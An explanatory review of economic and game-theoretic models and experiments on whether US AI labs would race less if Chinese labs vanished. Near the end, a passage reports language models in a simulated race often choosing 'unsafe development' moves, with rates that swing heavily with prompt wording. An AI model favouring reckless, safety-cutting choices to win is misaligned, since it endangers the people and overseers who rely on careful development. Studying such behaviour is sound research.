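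Wishing for a slower pace is easy, however, when the wish is for everybody to slow down. Amodei also expects that progress under pacing "will still seem fast". Without motives like these, there would have been no race to join. Sun recalls that DeepMind nearly ran out of money before Luke Nosek, a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, backed it because he personally believed AGI was possible, while other investors thought he was crazy.

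Motives would probably matter more if the rivals went away. Hassabis and Amodei have different ideas about how long AI should take, but competition has led them to release models at a similar rate. Without rivals, a lab run by Hassabis might take the extra ten years, while a lab run by someone who thought every month of delay killed patients and taught researchers nothing might not wait at all. Sun has also met influential people in AI who don't much mind whether humans or machines end up in charge. She thinks they are a minority, but a lab run by one of them would have little reason to wait.

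## What economic theory predicts when one competitor leaves

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether firms do more or less research when they have fewer competitors. Their models assume that firms care only about profit, which leaves out most of what drives Hassabis or Amodei. But commercial rivalry is a large part of why the labs hurry, and the models predict how the remaining firms would respond if one competitor left.

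### Schumpeter against Arrow

Joseph Schumpeter thought that large firms with some power over their markets did most of the innovating. *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) quotes a 1942 passage in which he traced the most conspicuous progress to "the doors of the large concerns". Firms pay for research because they expect to profit from it, and they expect less profit if rivals will copy the result immediately. On this view, losing a competitor could lead the remaining firms to innovate faster.

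Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite in 1962. Suppose an old product earns its maker $60 million a year and a new one would earn $100 million. A monopolist that already sells the old product gains only $40 million by inventing the new one, while a newcomer gains the full $100 million. The monopolist's weaker incentive to innovate is called the replacement effect, because the new product partly replaces its existing profits. Gilbert (2006) points out in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of these theories, that Arrow assumed the monopolist faces no competition, even for the new product. He adds that a monopolist may gain more than a newcomer if it can sell the old and new products side by side to different customers. AI labs sell their cheap and expensive models this way.

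Shapiro thinks Schumpeter and Arrow are compatible. A firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between what it will earn if it does and what it will earn if it doesn't, and rivals affect both amounts. For example, a lab might earn $10 a month from each of 100 million subscribers, or $1 billion. A better model would bring it 120 million subscribers at $12 each, or $1.44 billion. If the lab has no rivals, releasing the model is worth $440 million a month. If a rival is about to release a better model too, the lab might drop to 50 million subscribers at $6 each, or $300 million, if it doesn't release its own, so releasing it is worth $1.14 billion a month.

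If Chinese labs disappeared and OpenAI were the only rival with a better model on the way, Google would still face the fall to $300 million. The replacement effect slows down a lab that has no serious rivals left, and removing China would not put any American lab in that position.

Even a real monopolist might not slow down. Gilbert describes a model in which managers dislike the trouble of adopting new technology and adopt it only when competition threatens them with bankruptcy. Its creators note that the effect reverses if managers are "techno-freaks" who enjoy new technology, because competition then keeps them from overspending on it. AI labs look more like the techno-freaks, since some of their founders pursued AGI when hardly anyone would pay for it.

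### Paying to keep a newcomer out

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed why a monopolist might do more research than its challengers. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 without competitors. If a newcomer patents a new technology, the newcomer will earn 40 and the monopolist 30. The newcomer would pay up to 40 for the patent, but the monopolist would pay up to 70 to keep the newcomer from getting it. The monopolist can outbid the newcomer whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined, which is usually the case unless the new technology makes the old one worthless.

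This strategy, called pre-emption, is the best support in the general theory for the claim that labs hurry because of China. A firm that spends heavily to shut out one challenger would lose its reason if that challenger disappeared. But the argument requires a monopolist with a single challenger. When several firms already share a market, a firm that shuts out a newcomer pays the whole cost, while the others get much of the benefit.

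Pre-emption also requires that the highest spender is certain to win. Jennifer Reinganum assumed instead that spending only improves a firm's chances, and found that the established firm invests less than its challengers when the invention would make the old product obsolete. Gilbert replies that the established firm may still invest more than twice as much as a newcomer if the old product remains a close substitute. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that pre-emption also requires that no one can sell a patent. If the newcomer can sell its patent, the more efficient researcher always wins the race.

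### Races to an invention

In a research race, several firms compete to be first to an invention, and the winner gets most of the reward. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm chooses its investment at the start and luck decides who gets there first. With more firms in the race, each invests less because it has a smaller chance of recovering its money. If a rival leaves, the others invest more.

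*Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption and reverses the result. Each firm pays as it goes and stops paying when somebody wins, and it spends more when it has more rivals. A firm that fails this month can try again next month, unless a rival has already won. Each extra rival makes that more likely, so winning now becomes more urgent. The model therefore predicts that if a rival leaves, each remaining firm will spend less.

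AI labs have both kinds of cost. They pay for data centres mostly upfront, and they pay salaries and rent computing power only while the work continues. The theory therefore does not settle whether an American lab would spend more or less after a Chinese lab left. But Gilbert reports that in races of this kind, more competitors bring the expected date of discovery forward, so a departure should delay it.

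These models assume that the firms are level, but Chinese and American labs are not. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes two firms moving towards a finishing line, where the first to cross takes everything. The winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone, because a follower gives up if it is so far behind that the leader can always respond in time. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that only has to block its competitor's wind. New entrants that start far enough behind do not change the leader's pace either, and by the same logic the leader would not change its pace if they left.

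Followers have more hope when luck affects the race. In Harris and Vickers's model of such a race, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found the same for a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition*. Evidence from laboratory experiments is mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players made the most effort and followers the least, but in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind.

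Chinese AI models trail American ones by months, while the leading American labs often release comparable models within weeks of each other. Each leading American lab therefore has at least one American rival closer to it than any Chinese lab, and the economic models suggest that the closest rival determines how fast a firm moves. This argument would be weaker for an American lab a year ahead of the other American labs, because its nearest competitor might then be Chinese.

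A long lead may also let the leader slow down. Ulrich Doraszelski simulated races in which a firm's past research keeps improving its chances of success. In his results, as Gilbert summarises them, a leader with a large stock of knowledge can do less research while the follower works harder to catch up. This is close to Amodei's view that a long American lead would leave time for safety work. But the leader must be far ahead of every rival, and an American lab two years ahead of China may still be only two months ahead of another American lab.

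### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines these opposing effects in one model. Each industry has two firms, whose technology is either level or one step apart. Two level firms earn little if they compete hard on price, so each has a strong reason to get ahead and "escape competition". A firm that is behind can at best draw level, and fierce competition makes that less profitable, so it does less research.

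When competition is weak, firms that fall behind soon catch up, and evenly matched firms are slow to pull ahead. Most industries therefore have evenly matched firms, and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already fierce, most industries have a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition slows innovation down. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an upside-down U.

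The equations give a rough size for the effect. Suppose a leader's profit equals half the industry's sales, and a laggard that does no research still catches up by copying at a rate of 0.3. As competition goes from its weakest to its strongest, the research rate of a firm level with its rival rises from 0.47 to 0.74, while a laggard's falls from 0.38 to 0.24. Total innovation rises from 0.785 to 0.804, then falls to 0.790. The inverted U is almost flat here, but other numbers can make it steeper or leave only its rising or falling side.

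Aghion and colleagues found the same inverted U in British patent data, but their model is little help in predicting what happens when a competitor leaves, because it always has two firms. In the model, "more competition" means that the two collude less on price. Shapiro complains that economists in this field often use "competition" to mean easier copying rather than more rivals, and that policymakers then draw the wrong lessons. Using the inverted U to predict what American labs would do without China makes the same mistake.

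### Five firms and one prize

A simpler model does allow one firm to leave. Several firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend R wins with probability x/(x + R), so it expects a profit of Vx/(x + R) − x. An extra dollar raises its expected winnings by VR/(x + R)² dollars, and the firm keeps spending until that falls to one dollar. If all n firms are identical, R is (n − 1)x, so each firm spends V(n − 1)/n² and together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

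| Firms | Each firm spends | All firms spend |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16V | 0.80V |
| 4 | 0.1875V | 0.75V |
| 3 | 0.222V | 0.667V |
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V |
| 1 | almost nothing | almost nothing |

Suppose four of the five firms are American and one is Chinese. If the Chinese firm leaves, total spending falls by about 6%, from 0.80V to 0.75V. But each American firm has a better chance of winning, so it raises its spending from 0.16V to 0.1875V. Together, the four American firms increase their spending by 17%, from 0.64V to 0.75V. The American labs therefore speed up, although the race as a whole slows slightly. The race stops only if the last rival leaves, because a single firm wins the prize with any spending at all.

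Total spending also doesn't reliably show how fast technology is improving. Gilbert describes a model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in which firms cannot patent their discoveries, so each pays to make the same ones. Adding firms raises total spending, but each firm spends less and improves its technology less. If AI labs duplicate one another's work in this way, losing one could reduce total spending without delaying advances at the frontier.

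The example above treats all five firms as equal, which overstates the Chinese firm's strength. Suppose a unit of research costs each American firm 1 and the Chinese firm 1.25, because it has worse chips. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a general formula for unequal contestants, which puts total research here at 4/5.25 of V, or about 0.762V. The Chinese firm has about a 1 in 21 chance of winning. If it leaves, the American firms do about 3% more research, but total research still falls by 1.6%, to 0.75V. Total spending falls by more, 2.7%, because the Chinese firm's research cost more per unit. If the Chinese firm's unit cost were above 1.33, it would not compete at all, so its exit would change nothing.

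### What would change the result

The example assumes the prize stays the same size after the Chinese firm leaves, which may be wrong. Customers can run Chinese open-weight models instead of paying an American lab, and Shapiro notes that such fast imitation weakens the incentive to innovate. Without such imitation, the winner could charge more. If the prize grew by 10%, the four American firms would together spend 0.825V, more than all five firms spent before. Growth of 6.7% would cancel the effect of losing an equal rival, and growth of 1.6% would cancel that of losing the weaker one.

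The example also assumes that firms don't care who wins if they lose, but Amodei does. Suppose each American firm dreads a Chinese victory as much as it wants its own. The four American firms then spend 0.79V together when they face an equally strong Chinese rival, and 0.75V when that rival leaves. They slow down by only 5%, or by about 1.5% if the rival is the weaker one. Fear of a Chinese victory has little effect on the pace here because the American firms already have strong reasons to outspend each other.

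Government money could matter more. Suppose the five firms are equal again, but Washington pays a fifth of the American firms' research costs for as long as they have a foreign rival. Together, the American firms do about 0.91V of research with the subsidy. If the Chinese firm leaves and the subsidy ends, they do 0.75V, a fall of 17%. So American labs could slow down considerably without China if the rivalry brings them money they would not otherwise get.

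The example assumes that all the firms choose their spending at the same time and know how strong the others are, but real labs watch one another. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), three firms that move one after another spend a total of 0.789V, more than four firms that move at once, because the early movers spend extra to discourage those that follow. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) shows that when players know their own ability but not their rivals', total effort can fall as the organiser admits more players. The example also leaves out any shared risk of disaster, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) add to models of AI competition.

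Finally, the firms would all like an agreement to spend less, but it would need a law or some other means of enforcement. Without the Chinese firm, four American firms spend 0.75V between them on a prize worth V, so each expects a profit of 0.0625V. If all four halved their spending, each would still have one chance in four of winning and would expect about 0.156V. But any one of them could then raise its expected profit to about 0.22V by spending 0.25V while the others kept to the agreement.

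If the weaker Chinese firm is back in the race but outside the agreement, its most profitable response to the American firms halving their research is to do nearly five times as much as before. Its chance of winning then rises from one in 21 to one in three. The American firms still expect more profit than before, 0.078V each instead of 0.057V, because they save more on research than they lose from their smaller chance of winning. Firms that cared only about money would therefore sign, but a government that cared which country won would try to stop them. So a foreign rival too weak to affect how fast American labs race could still be the main obstacle to an agreement between them. The obstacle is smaller if the rival cannot speed up, and Chinese labs would struggle to do five times as much research while they are short of chips.

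## Models built for AI races

In an ordinary research race, the worst that can happen to a firm is losing to a rival. Models of AI races add the risk of a disaster that would ruin every firm, including the winner, and that becomes more likely when any firm hurries. A lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its better odds of winning but bears only part of the added danger. The danger it creates for others is called the shared-hazard externality.

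When a foreign lab leaves such a race, the remaining labs may slow down on their own or find it easier to hold back together. If several American labs remain, the models support the second effect more than the first.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later work builds on, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. A winner that chose a precaution of 0.6 has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as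 a disaster.

A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is more likely to win, but its victory is more dangerous. Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. With n teams, the two effects balance when each chooses a precaution level of µ/(en). If µ is 3 and e is 1, five teams choose 0.6 each, and the risk of disaster is 40%. With four teams, the risk is 25%.

Only the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) matters here, so reducing every team's enmity by a fifth would lower the risk as much as removing one team in five. In the model, every team has the same enmity towards every other, but Amodei clearly fears a Chinese victory more than a Google one. If the average enmity also fell when the Chinese team left, the risk would fall by more than 15 percentage points.

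More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and others' skill. With the same five teams, the risk is 50% if each knows only its own skill and 54% if all of them know everyone's. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. American labs probably know more about one another than about Chinese labs. If the foreign team left, and the race went from five teams that knew nobody's skill to four that knew everyone's, the risk would rise from 40% to 48%.

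More teams can even make the race safer when each knows only its own skill, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat a larger field. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk rises only slightly, from about 0.5% to 0.6%, when one of five teams leaves. A bigger limitation is that the model describes how careful the winner is but not how long the race takes, so it is better suited to questions about testing than about pace.

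### Speed or safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and reaching AGI becomes more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

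If a Chinese lab disappeared, its chips would probably go with it, so its exit would not be quite the same as dividing a fixed pool among fewer firms. But according to the summary, each firm also puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter. By the same logic, the American labs should put a smaller share into speed after a rival leaves. A merger between two American labs would also reduce the number of firms, without any change in China.

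In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer only when the number of competing firms is below the critical market size. So if export controls redirected chips from China to American labs, AGI would arrive earlier, but it would be safer only if few enough labs were still competing.

Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from rivals' experiments. Chinese labs usually follow American ones, so American labs would probably have nearly as much reason to wait without them.

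### The price of one more month

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much safer a month of delay must make the world before a lab will accept the delay. Gan's model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its AI at each stage, but it also faces the danger of its existing systems for longer. A disaster at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If there is no disaster, one lab wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning.

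Gan measures danger as a rate that adds up over time. If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept another month as long as it reduced the total danger by 0.25 percentage points, which is what the delay costs them in postponed profits. Labs that choose separately demand about 8.25 points. The general formula is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets the number of labs, N, at 3; the monthly cost of waiting, r, at 0.25%; the strength with which a month's head start improves a lab's odds, κ, at 0.075; and the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, π, at 0.5. The cost of waiting contributes 0.25 percentage points. The shared hazard adds 0.5, because a lab that waits alone reduces the danger by only a third as much as if all three waited. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5.

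Under one rule, the labs would take 69 months and have a 6% chance of disaster, the same result the formula gives for a lab with no rivals. Gan's calculations for other numbers of labs show how much these figures depend on how many remain.

| Labs | Computing power spent on research | Months to finish | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
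| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Gan's labs are all American, but a Chinese lab can be treated as one more competitor. Removing it changes nothing if four American labs remain, because they are already running at the highest speed the model allows. If two remain, the race takes about ten months longer. The model's assumptions somewhat favor the idea that Chinese labs matter, since a lab six months behind still has 64% of the odds of one that is level. In Harris and Vickers's race, a follower that far behind might give up.

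The table is based on the assumption that the total danger stays the same however many labs share it. Gan also considers the case in which each lab adds its own danger. Four labs then demand about 8 points for a month's delay and three demand 8.25, so if one of the four left, the others would speed up slightly. The total danger would still fall, because one source of it would be gone.

Most of the numbers are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model implies that if labs race this fast despite this much danger, losses from waiting and the shared hazard are not enough to explain their speed. But because the contest was fitted to an assumed speed, the model is not evidence that the contest is why real labs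 hurry.

Even within the model, the contest's share of the added risk depends on which cause Gan removes first and on how dangerous full speed is assumed to be. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the drop to the 6% under a common rule. Removing the shared hazard first cuts the chance to 33%, so the contest accounts for only 39% of the full drop. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share over both orders is 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, labs would race past the assumed speed even without a contest, because they would gain so little by waiting. Surveys of AI researchers put the median risk at 5 to 10%. Gan replies that those surveys do not assume a full-speed race, so their figures should be lower than the model's.

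With fewer labs, a smaller prize is also enough to make rivals follow one lab's slowdown. Gan finds that when the race is nearly level, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab would keep without winning, where N is the number of labs. That threshold is 15 times with five labs, 8 with four, and 3 with three. With two labs, any prize is enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, according to the summary of their work, and expect rivals to slow down whenever one firm credibly commits to caution. But Gan finds that even if one of three labs slows almost to a halt, the others only cut research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of disaster is still 57%.

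Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six American AI and chip companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs in the model would respond by racing harder, and the chance of disaster would fall only to 54%. If a common rule also set how much research they did, the chance would be 4%. The calculation includes three American labs and no foreign ones, so the racing in it comes from competition among those three.

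### Watching the other side stop

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, whereas Armstrong's teams and Gan's labs choose their pace only once. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. AI is harmless as long as neither firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If either does, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

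A firm's profits grow at rate α as it advances and shrink at rate β as its rival advances. If both firms advance only as fast as safety does, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If the danger of racing is smaller than that, the firms race, even if each can see everything the other does. A firm that keeps pace with safety while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α. If the danger is between these two amounts, the firms can keep racing or keep pace with safety, because each wants to do whatever the other does. If the danger exceeds the higher amount, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't, so a permanent race breaks down.

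In the middle range, a promise between labs can change the outcome, depending on whether they can check that it is being kept. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model stays hidden inside the firm for a time before release, so a firm that breaks its promise can build up a lead before its rival notices. The growth and discount rates from one of their illustrations allow a rough calculation if the danger is constant. When the danger is midway between the limits of 0.5 and 1, pacing lasts only if the hidden period is less than about a fifth of the average time a full-speed race would take to end in disaster. When the danger is 0.6, closer to the lower limit, the hidden period has to be less than about a twentieth of that time.

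This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous because their teams learn how strong their rivals are and cannot respond to what a rival does next. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has kept its word, and losing a foreign rival might make that easier to check. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the labs, such as the research group METR, could reveal hidden models. American labs could agree to that among themselves, but including a Chinese lab would probably require a treaty.

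In the same economists' *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the danger comes only from further development. A firm with no active rival still advances until the extra profit no longer justifies the danger. Firms with rivals stop later, but there is a limit to how far they go if they can see each other stop. In one example, firms compete for market share, and the formula extends to any number of firms. Five firms could reach at most 4.26 units of technology, four could reach 4.15 and two could reach 3.47, while a single firm stops at about 1.01. Removing one of five firms therefore lowers the maximum by less than 3%, compared with about 70% for removing one of two.

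Distrust can also keep firms racing. If firms learn late that a rival has stopped, and each thinks its rival may be the type that never stops, low enough trust makes both race until disaster strikes. Many Americans think Chinese labs are of this type, so removing those labs would remove one cause of distrust. Removing them would not help if the American labs thought the same of one another.

### A foreign rival outside the rules

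In both of their papers, Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, which they suggest could stand for the US and China. If the firms are instead two American labs, a Chinese lab that never pauses could undermine their agreement. Danger depends on the most advanced AI anywhere, so once the Chinese lab caught up, the American labs could no longer limit the danger by pacing themselves.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long catching up might take by adding a foreign follower to the model of the labs. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. It gets less help as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. With as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The 6 and 12 months again come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan calculated the 81% from them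 rather than from measurements.

On these numbers, the US could slow down for several months without losing its lead, but the timing of the delay would matter. Gan finds that a monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a disaster but raises the world's. This is because the limit slows the leader most near the end of the race, when both sides' systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. This objection to a domestic rule would disappear if there were no foreign follower. In Gan's model of the labs, they slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately publishes its findings about capabilities, since none can then get ahead. Removing foreign rivals would help here too, because they would also see the published findings, an effect that Gan leaves out.

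A verified agreement to pause would not remove the rival either. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up to the frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under 6 after a two-year pause. The countries can sustain the agreement for almost 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. They cannot sustain it at all if monitoring costs twice as much.

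If China fell far behind instead, the result might depend on the leader's confidence and its fear of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. Nearly level states tend to race, as Amodei argued. A clear leader that fears catastrophe may pause, even though the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A leader that is confident of success and less afraid may race too. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at expert surveys.

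### What the models leave out

Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single player, so if the American player decides to pause, all its labs pause. That assumption fits a government that can impose a slowdown, but it leaves out the problem of getting OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down together. Gan's model of three labs covers that problem but has no foreign rival, and the model with a follower treats the American side as one frontier. None of these models includes both several competing American labs and a weaker Chinese lab.

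The labs in Gan's model also earn nothing from customers during the race. Real labs need that income to pay for their next AI models, and they lose customers when a rival releases something better. But a lab that does less research has more computing power to sell, which makes slowing down cheaper. Gan does not calculate which effect is larger.

The labs in Gan's and Fudenberg and Koh's models also all agree on how dangerous AI is, but real lab leaders disagree. A leader who thinks the risk is small will accept less delay and may break an agreement that more worried rivals would have kept, and that leader could as easily be in the US as in China. On the other hand, the modeled labs care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would find it easier to hold back.

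## Laboratory experiments on racing behaviour

Models of AI races make assumptions about how competitors respond to one another, and researchers can test some of those assumptions by paying people to take part in a simulated race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They paired each volunteer with a stranger and asked both to act for companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose between safe and unsafe development.

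### How the game works

A safe move takes a company one step forward, and an unsafe move takes it one and a half. Unsafe moves also earn more points. If both companies choose safe moves, each earns 1 point, and if both choose unsafe moves, each earns 2. If only one chooses an unsafe move, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6.

Whoever has taken the most steps at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. But a winner, unlike a loser, may then suffer a "setback" that wipes out all their points. The chance of a setback depends on the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, and its maximum is 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game.

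Suppose two players, Ann and Ben, play the 60% version.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's steps so far | Ben's steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 6 | 6.5 |

From round five on, a virtual die gives the race a 20% chance of ending after each round, so races last nine rounds on average. If this race ends after round five, Ben wins by half a step and has 108.4 points, worth £2.17. Three of his five moves were unsafe, so he has a 36% chance of losing everything. Ann keeps 6.6 points, worth 13p.

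If the race continues, Ann has a good reason to play unsafe in round six. It could bring her level, and she loses nothing by playing unsafe as long as she stays behind.

If both players always play safe, each can expect 59 points, compared with only 27 if both always play unsafe in the 60% version. But safety is hard to sustain, because a player who makes one unsafe move in nine rounds against a rival who always plays safe takes the whole prize, with less than a 7% chance of a setback.

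### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose unsafe about equally often, 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which players chose unsafe 64.0% of the time. That is less than eight percentage points higher than at 90%, and the difference is uncertain because the later version drew a different mix of people (67 of its 97 players were South African, compared with 24 of 105 at 60%). The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for the players' backgrounds and for the pairing.

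Players' taste for risk didn't predict whether they played unsafe either. The experiment measured it before the race by having each player pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

The best predictor of a player's move was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that the player would do the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. For a player who otherwise had a 50% chance of playing unsafe, that would raise the chance to about 65% to 70%.

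The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. In the most detailed regression, when both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the regression left out the player's opening move. Players whose own last move was unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to play unsafe again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not establish cause.

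Falling behind is also hard to separate from facing a reckless rival in this game. Every player takes at least one step per round, so a player can only be behind if the rival has made more unsafe moves.

### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human figure of 56%, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

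People and AI models can behave differently even when their averages are similar. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of the human choices, but only 7% in the model of GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, playing unsafe almost every time at the 10% risk level and almost never at 90%.

The models are poor stand-ins for lab managers, because their choices depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive, the rate of unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The full test of understanding covered only Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly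 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. The table shows how often each model played unsafe, averaged over the three risk levels. The two-company figures come from a separate set of races.

| Model | 2 companies | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
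|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14% | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55% | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Both models showed slightly more unsafe play with four companies than with five, and less with three than with four. Each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, so some of these differences may be chance.

Adding companies to the race also made caution less profitable, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of lower profits from the effect of more rivals. The companies share the reward for each round, so when all of them play safe, each earns 1 point in a race of two, a third of a point in a race of three and nothing in a race of four. In a race of five, each loses 0.2 points. Real labs also divide a market between them, but nobody knows whether their profits from careful work fall at a similar rate as rivals are added.

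Position in the race mattered a little. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 85% and 87%. But when the prompt described a bold executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe moves put a company in the lead to begin with.

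### Which rival a lab would be chasing

Suppose three American labs are a month apart and a Chinese lab is seven months behind the leader. If being behind makes companies take risks, the second and third American labs would still be under pressure if the Chinese lab vanished, because they would still be behind the leader. In that case, the order among the top labs matters more than a distant foreign rival. A Chinese lab would matter more if it were close enough to overtake one of the American labs.

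The stronger finding, that players copy a rival's last move, gives more reason to worry about a distant rival. If American labs behave this way, a Chinese lab that released a powerful model after little testing might provoke them to do the same, even if it were seven months behind. Removing that lab would remove one source of provocation. The human experiment cannot show whether people copy distant rivals less than close ones, because each player had only one rival and was rarely far from it.

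Followers behave differently in experiments on patent races, where players choose how much to spend on research. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) found that fiercer competition made level firms invest more and firms that were behind invest less, especially when the race was short. Followers also held back in Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, but David Zizzo's test of Harris and Vickers's model showed no clear pattern of this kind.

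These results can be compatible. A firm far behind saves money by cutting research, whereas a losing player in the AI race game gives up nothing by making an unsafe move. A lab that is behind might therefore both spend less on research and take fewer precautions than the leader.

### What the games leave out

The prize in the human experiment was worth £2, and no player could earn a bonus of more than £5. Players had no investors or customers who might leave a slow company. The prize stayed at 100 points however many companies took part, whereas a real prize might grow if a rival left. A setback hurt only the company that caused it, so the games left out the shared danger that is central to many of the formal models.

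The games also measure caution better than pace. A die decides when the race ends, so two players who always play safe finish no later than two who never do. The players could not talk to each other or sign an agreement, so the experiments provide little evidence about slowing by agreement. Players could see exactly what a rival had just done, and they tended to answer a safe move with a safe one, but labs see much less of one another's testing.

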